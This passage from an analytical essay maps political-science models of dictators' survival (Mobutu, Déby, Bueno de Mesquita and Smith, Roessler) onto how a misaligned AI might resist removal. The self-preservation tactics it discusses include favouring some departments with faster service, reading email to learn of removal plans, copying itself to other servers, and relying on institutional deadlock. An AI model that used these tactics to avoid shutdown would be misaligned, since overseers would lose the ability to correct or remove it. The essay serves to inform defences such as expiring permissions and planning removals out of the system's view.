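This process requires people with different thresholds. Ten copies of an AI with the same threshold would all start at once if it were zero, and would never start if each required 20 per cent support. A gradual revolt is more plausible among different models, or among copies whose work has put them in very different situations. The rapid growth of the message board that OpenAI's agents used looks like a threshold process, but the agents may have discovered the board at different times.

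The model may be more useful for understanding people who work with an AI they distrust. If a ministry's managers reward staff for using its AI system, an official who thinks the system is unreliable has reason to keep quiet, and may not know that half the office agrees. The system would seem to have wide support, much as an unpopular dictator does, but that apparent support could vanish within a week of one embarrassing mistake. High usage figures are therefore weak evidence that staff would defend an AI against a proposal to remove it. An anonymous survey would be better evidence, provided the AI didn't process the answers.

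### Paying one group to refuse

Acemoglu and Robinson's model of elites in democracies explains how a group can keep power after losing its legal right to it. In 2004, they and the economist Thierry Verdier wrote another model to explain how rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire could rob nearly everyone in the country and stay in office for decades.

In this model, two groups can remove the ruler only by acting together. One group proposes a challenge. The ruler hears of this and makes an offer to the other group, which then decides whether to join the challenge.

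Suppose each group would gain 10 from the ruler's removal. A ruler who can pay 11 offers it to the second group, which does better by refusing to join, so he survives. A ruler who can pay only 5 falls, because the second group prefers 10.

The first group can work this out in advance, so if the ruler could pay 11, it never makes the proposal and he never has to pay. He goes on robbing both groups, and an outsider sees neither bribes nor opposition. The absence of bribes is therefore weak evidence about whether a ruler could buy off his opponents.

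Punishment strengthens the ruler by giving him more to spend on bribes and by leaving challengers worse off than if they had done nothing. If he has only 5 of his own but can seize 6 from whoever challenges him, he can offer the second group 11. Oil revenue and foreign aid also help, because he can spend them on bribes without taxing anyone. Impatience among his opponents helps too, because most of what they would gain from removing him lies in future years of better government, and people who care little about the future will accept a smaller bribe.

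Mobutu freely granted and withdrew favor. In 1977 a court sentenced his foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, to death for treason. Mobutu pardoned Nguza and later made him prime minister. Nguza then fled abroad and denounced the regime, but in the mid-1980s he came home and became Mobutu's ambassador in Washington. Anyone tempted to join a challenge could see both how Mobutu might punish them and what he might give them instead.

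The result depends on the two groups being unable to pay each other. Together they gain 20 from removing the ruler, so if the first group could promise the second up to 10 of its own gain, it could outbid even a ruler with 11. In the model, they cannot make such a promise binding. Ministries under one government are in a better position, since a cabinet can move money between their budgets and enforce the decision.

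### Fear of the rival group's leader

A ruler can survive without being able to bribe anybody. In a 2007 model by the economist Gerard Padró i Miquel, a ruler depends on the support of his own group, which he also robs. His supporters could remove him, but they tolerate him because removing him might let the leader of a rival group take power, and that leader would take even more from them.

Suppose the supporters get 4 a year under the present ruler, and would get 10 under a decent replacement from their own group and nothing under the rival group's leader. If removing the ruler gives the rival group a 70 per cent chance of taking over, removal is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the supporters, so they keep him. He could take almost 1 more from them before they changed their minds. If the rival group's chance is only 50 per cent, removal is worth 5, and he has to give them more or they will remove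 him.

The rival group's leader could also be greedy in power, because his own supporters would be afraid of losing power to the group that rules now. Both groups can therefore end up poor under leaders they dislike. This requires that whoever governs can treat the two groups differently. Supporters would have less to fear from a rival who had to tax everyone at the same rate.

Governments could protect a suspect AI for a similar reason. A defence ministry might keep its best system, despite distrusting it, to avoid falling behind a hostile country whose AI was equally suspect. If officials in that country reasoned the same way, both systems would stay in use. Neither AI would have to do anything to bring this about, because the governments already feared each other.

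That fear is sometimes correct. If a foreign attack is likely, a government may be better off keeping an AI it doubts, just as the supporters in Padró i Miquel's model aren't making a mistake by backing their ruler. An agreement to remove both countries' systems at the same time would help more than persuading either government that it has nothing to fear, although each would need a way to check that the other had complied.

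### Which of a ruler's powers a deployed AI has

The rulers in Padró i Miquel's model and in Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's model are full incumbents. They control the state's revenue, reward some people and punish others, usually have time to respond to a challenge, and stay in office if their opponents can't agree. A deployed AI has these advantages to very different degrees.

Revenue is the weakest of these. A payment agent handles a ministry's money but doesn't own it, and a payment large enough to win over a department would probably show up in the accounts. An AI could offer good work instead. If it answered one department's requests in an hour and another's in a week, the favoured department would have more to lose from the AI's removal, and might oppose it without suspecting that the difference was deliberate.

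An AI can get some benefit from rewarding people secretly, but secret punishment will rarely deter anyone. Mobutu's treatment of Nguza discouraged others because everybody knew who had ordered it. Slow service will not frighten a department into supporting the AI if the department blames the network. If the AI told the department that the slow service was a punishment, the department would have excellent grounds for removing the AI.

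The chance to respond varies most between institutions. An AI that can read a ministry's email might learn of a proposal to remove it before the minister does. But if officials decide on the removal in a meeting and an engineer revokes the AI's credentials that night, it has no time to make anyone an offer. In the numerical example, even the ruler who could pay 11 would fall if both groups agreed before he heard about it. An institution can therefore weaken this protection considerably by planning a removal where the AI can't read about it.

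An AI can survive by default even if it has none of the other powers. Suppose the finance and health ministries share an AI system, and neither can replace it without the other's signature. Both want to replace it, but with systems from different suppliers. Each ministry values its own choice at 10, the other's choice at −1, and the present system at 0. Each therefore vetoes the other's choice, and the present system stays.

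The AI in this example has no money, rewards nobody and doesn't know that the ministries are discussing it. It is as safe from removal as a ruler with 11 to spend, but calling this divide and rule would be misleading, because the ministries divided themselves. They could remove the AI by tossing a coin to choose between the two replacements, which would be worth 4.5 to each ministry.

The ministries could also change what happens when they disagree. If the AI's permissions expired every year unless both ministries renewed them, disagreement would remove the system instead of protecting it. Expiry dates have drawbacks, since an unrelated quarrel might cut off a service that hospitals depend on, and officials may start renewing everything without review. They are still an easy way to take this power from an AI, because the power comes from the institution's own rules.

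At present, human institutions resemble the ruler in these models more than any AI does, because they have the revenue and the legal right to decide who keeps a post. If two AI systems could defeat an institution only by acting together, its managers might try to reward one of them for exposing the other. For this to work, that AI would have to want something the managers could give, such as the preservation of its weights, and believe that they would keep their word. The managers would also have to learn of the plot in time, which the ruler always does in Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's model.

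### When a ruler fears both coups and revolts

A ruler rarely knows whether the next threat will come from ministers or from the public, and protecting against one can make the other worse. In *Political Succession*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017) combine coups, mass revolts and purges in a single model. As in their earlier work, the ruler depends on a coalition of essential supporters who stay loyal because they expect future rewards.

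If ordinary people begin to organise, the coalition's members can help the ruler suppress them, join them, or carry out a coup. In 2019, after weeks of mass protests, insiders removed Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan, which eased the pressure from the crowds. Insiders can also turn on a ruler when nobody is protesting. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for decades while he ruined the economy, but they deserted him when he grew frail and they feared his wife would succeed him.

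A ruler who mainly fears a revolt tries to prevent one by widening the coalition and spending more on things that benefit everyone, so fewer people want to rebel. A ruler who mainly fears a coup purges the coalition and relies on fewer people. If both dangers are high, the ruler has to guess which is worse.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, tested these predictions with 7,269 yearly observations from 162 countries. They first estimated each ruler's risk of facing a coup or a revolution, then checked whether those estimates predicted changes in coalition size, measured from 0 to 1. In one of the simpler versions of the analysis, an extra 10 percentage points of coup risk was associated with a coalition about 0.04 smaller three years later. The same increase in the risk of revolution was associated with a coalition about 0.014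 larger. Medium-sized coalitions changed the most.

The estimates are poor at predicting which years will have a coup or a revolution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, because rulers work to prevent the ones they can see coming. Kuran also thought revolutions were hard to predict, but because people hide their opinions. Their explanation is plausible, but a bad model would also predict badly. Better evidence comes from comparing rulers who stayed in power with rulers who fell. A high risk of removal went with much bigger institutional changes only among those who stayed.

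In their later book *Anticipating Instability*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2025) argue that fear of coups and revolutions changes how people are governed more than the events themselves do. If people respond to AI in the same way, institutions may change a great deal before any system attempts a takeover. A long period without an attempt could then mean either that the precautions had worked or that a patient AI was waiting.

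An institution worried about AI can face a version of the ruler's guess. If it fears the systems it has already deployed, it should give fewer of them access, but if it fears an AI attacking from outside, it may want more AI on its own networks, as some players in RAND's exercise did. An institution that feared both might reasonably switch between the two policies as the evidence changed.

The model's account of purges applies to AI better than its account of revolts. Governments can calm a discontented population with schools and hospitals, but an escaped AI has no use for either. It might value computing power or a promise not to delete it, though giving computing power to a hostile system would probably make it more dangerous.

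The AI can also take the ruler's place in this model. Coalition members start looking for a new patron when they learn that the ruler is terminally ill, because a dying ruler can't reward them for long. A firm retirement date might have the same effect on people who depend on an AI, since they have little reason to build more work around a system that will soon be gone. One advantage of announcing a retirement in advance is therefore that it can weaken the system's human support, but it also gives a misaligned system time to respond. Which effect matters more depends on whether an institution is more worried about its staff's attachment or the AI's aims.

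### Whether removing an AI creates a rebel

A purge can turn insiders into rebels. *The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) studied rulers in sub-Saharan Africa who excluded whole ethnic groups from the central government. It combined existing data on which groups held power with new data on the ethnicity of people behind coups and rebellions, and found that exclusion lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of a civil war. Rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power. In the three years after a purge, those allies and their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime.

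Chad had a purge like this in 1989. Idriss Déby had commanded the army for Hissène Habré and helped him win power. When Habré accused him of planning a coup, Déby fled to Sudan, gathered a force that drew heavily on his own Zaghawa people, and overthrew Habré in December 1990. The purge kept Déby from using Habré's army in a coup, but it did not keep him from raising a rebel force abroad.

These rulers had reasons for acting as they did. The Peace Research Institute Oslo explains in a note on Roessler's later book that no member of such a coalition can credibly promise not to seize power, so members build personal networks inside the security services. In that book, Roessler (2016) describes the ruler as trapped between coups and civil war, and argues that rulers tend to prefer the risk of a distant civil war to that of a palace coup. A review titled *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and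 State Power in Africa* adds that a government and its rivals are more likely to share power when both are strong, which makes rebellion less likely and a coup more likely.

The sixteenfold increase is a ratio, so if an included group had a 0.1 per cent chance of rebelling, exclusion would raise it to only 1.6 per cent. Rulers also tend to purge people they have some reason to distrust, and some of those people might have rebelled anyway, so exclusion may not have caused the whole increase.

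Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, reaches a similar result to Roessler's, but traces the danger to the weakening of the ruler's remaining forces rather than to the people the ruler throws out. Coup-proofing weakens an army, which then does worse against rebels. Powell found that African states with more rival forces to counterbalance the army had a significantly higher risk of civil conflict.

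Roessler's route mostly doesn't apply to an AI that an institution removes cleanly. Déby left with followers, military experience and somewhere to go, whereas an AI that loses its credentials and has no other copies running doesn't leave at all. Even if its developer keeps the weights, they can't do anything until somebody runs them.

It applies better when the AI can keep running somewhere else after it is removed. A system that learns of its removal in time might copy itself to another computer, taking knowledge of the institution's passwords and procedures with it. If the weights are public, anyone can run another copy, though that copy won't remember the removed one's work. The institution should find out where else the system might be running, and change any passwords the system has seen, before treating the removal as complete.

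Powell's route seems more relevant to AI, because an institution that removes its AI may lose its best defence against other AI. Suppose an agency estimates a 5 per cent chance of a disaster caused by its own AI and a 2 per cent chance of one caused by an outside AI. Removing its own AI reduces the insider risk to 1 per cent but raises the outsider risk to 4 per cent, so the total risk falls from about 7 to about 5 per cent. If the outsider risk rose to 8 per cent instead, removal would increase the total to about 9 per cent.

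How much protection against attack an agency loses by removing AI depends on what the AI does. The agency loses none if it stops using AI to draft memos, but it may lose a lot if it takes AI off network security. It could instead keep the system there and remove its access to payments and email. African rulers had fewer ways to restrict a general while keeping his protection, because a general who could defend the capital could usually also attack the palace.

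Frequent attacks make removal less likely. In a model by Mingxing Liu and co-authors, dictators tolerate threatening lieutenants because they need those lieutenants' skill to survive emergencies. Meanwhile, the lieutenants build their own power bases, which can end in a purge, a coup or a civil war. An agency under constant cyberattack might keep a suspect AI for the same reason, and the AI would gain permissions with every emergency it handled well.

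Rulers and AI developers should also view a distant rebellion differently. A ruler may survive for years while rebels hold a province far from the capital, and human rebels can't copy themselves. Copies of an AI could multiply on computers anywhere, and governments have no good way to remove them all. An institution that suspects its AI might therefore prefer to watch it closely for another week, if it needs that time to make sure no copy gets out.

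### Matching the model to the AI's powers

Two AI systems with the same misaligned aims could need very different models. Suppose one is a copy that has escaped its developer and rents servers under a false name. The other is a system shared by the finance and health ministries, which reads their email and issues small payments. The best model to start with is the one built around the power the AI most needs to keep. For the escaped copy, this is concealment, since any host that identified it could switch it off. The ministries' system isn't hidden, and what it most needs is that neither ministry can remove it alone. Without that protection, it would lose its post at once.

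| Power the AI holds | Model family | Escaped copy on rented servers | System shared by two ministries |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can hide among people who might report it | Insurgency as a contest for information | Best starting point: find out who could report it and what would persuade them | Little use unless it also has copies outside |
| Others would join it if enough had already joined | Revolt as a threshold process | Useful if different AI models might join it | More useful for predicting when staff will admit their doubts |
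| It carries orders or controls how people execute them | Coups as coordination games | Doesn't apply | Applies if it tries to seize more power |
| Its principal needs it for protection or essential work | Guardianship and power-sharing | Doesn't apply | Applies, and more strongly with each new permission |
| It can reward some opponents and hears of its removal in time | Paying one group to refuse | Doesn't apply, because it has no post to defend | Applies in part: it can read the email and do favours, but has little money |
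| It stays if its opponents disagree | Survival by default, including fear of a rival | Doesn't apply where a single host can switch it off | Best starting point: change the rule so that disagreement removes it |
| It has copies both inside and outside | Joint model of coups and revolts | Applies if another copy still has a post | Applies if a copy has escaped |
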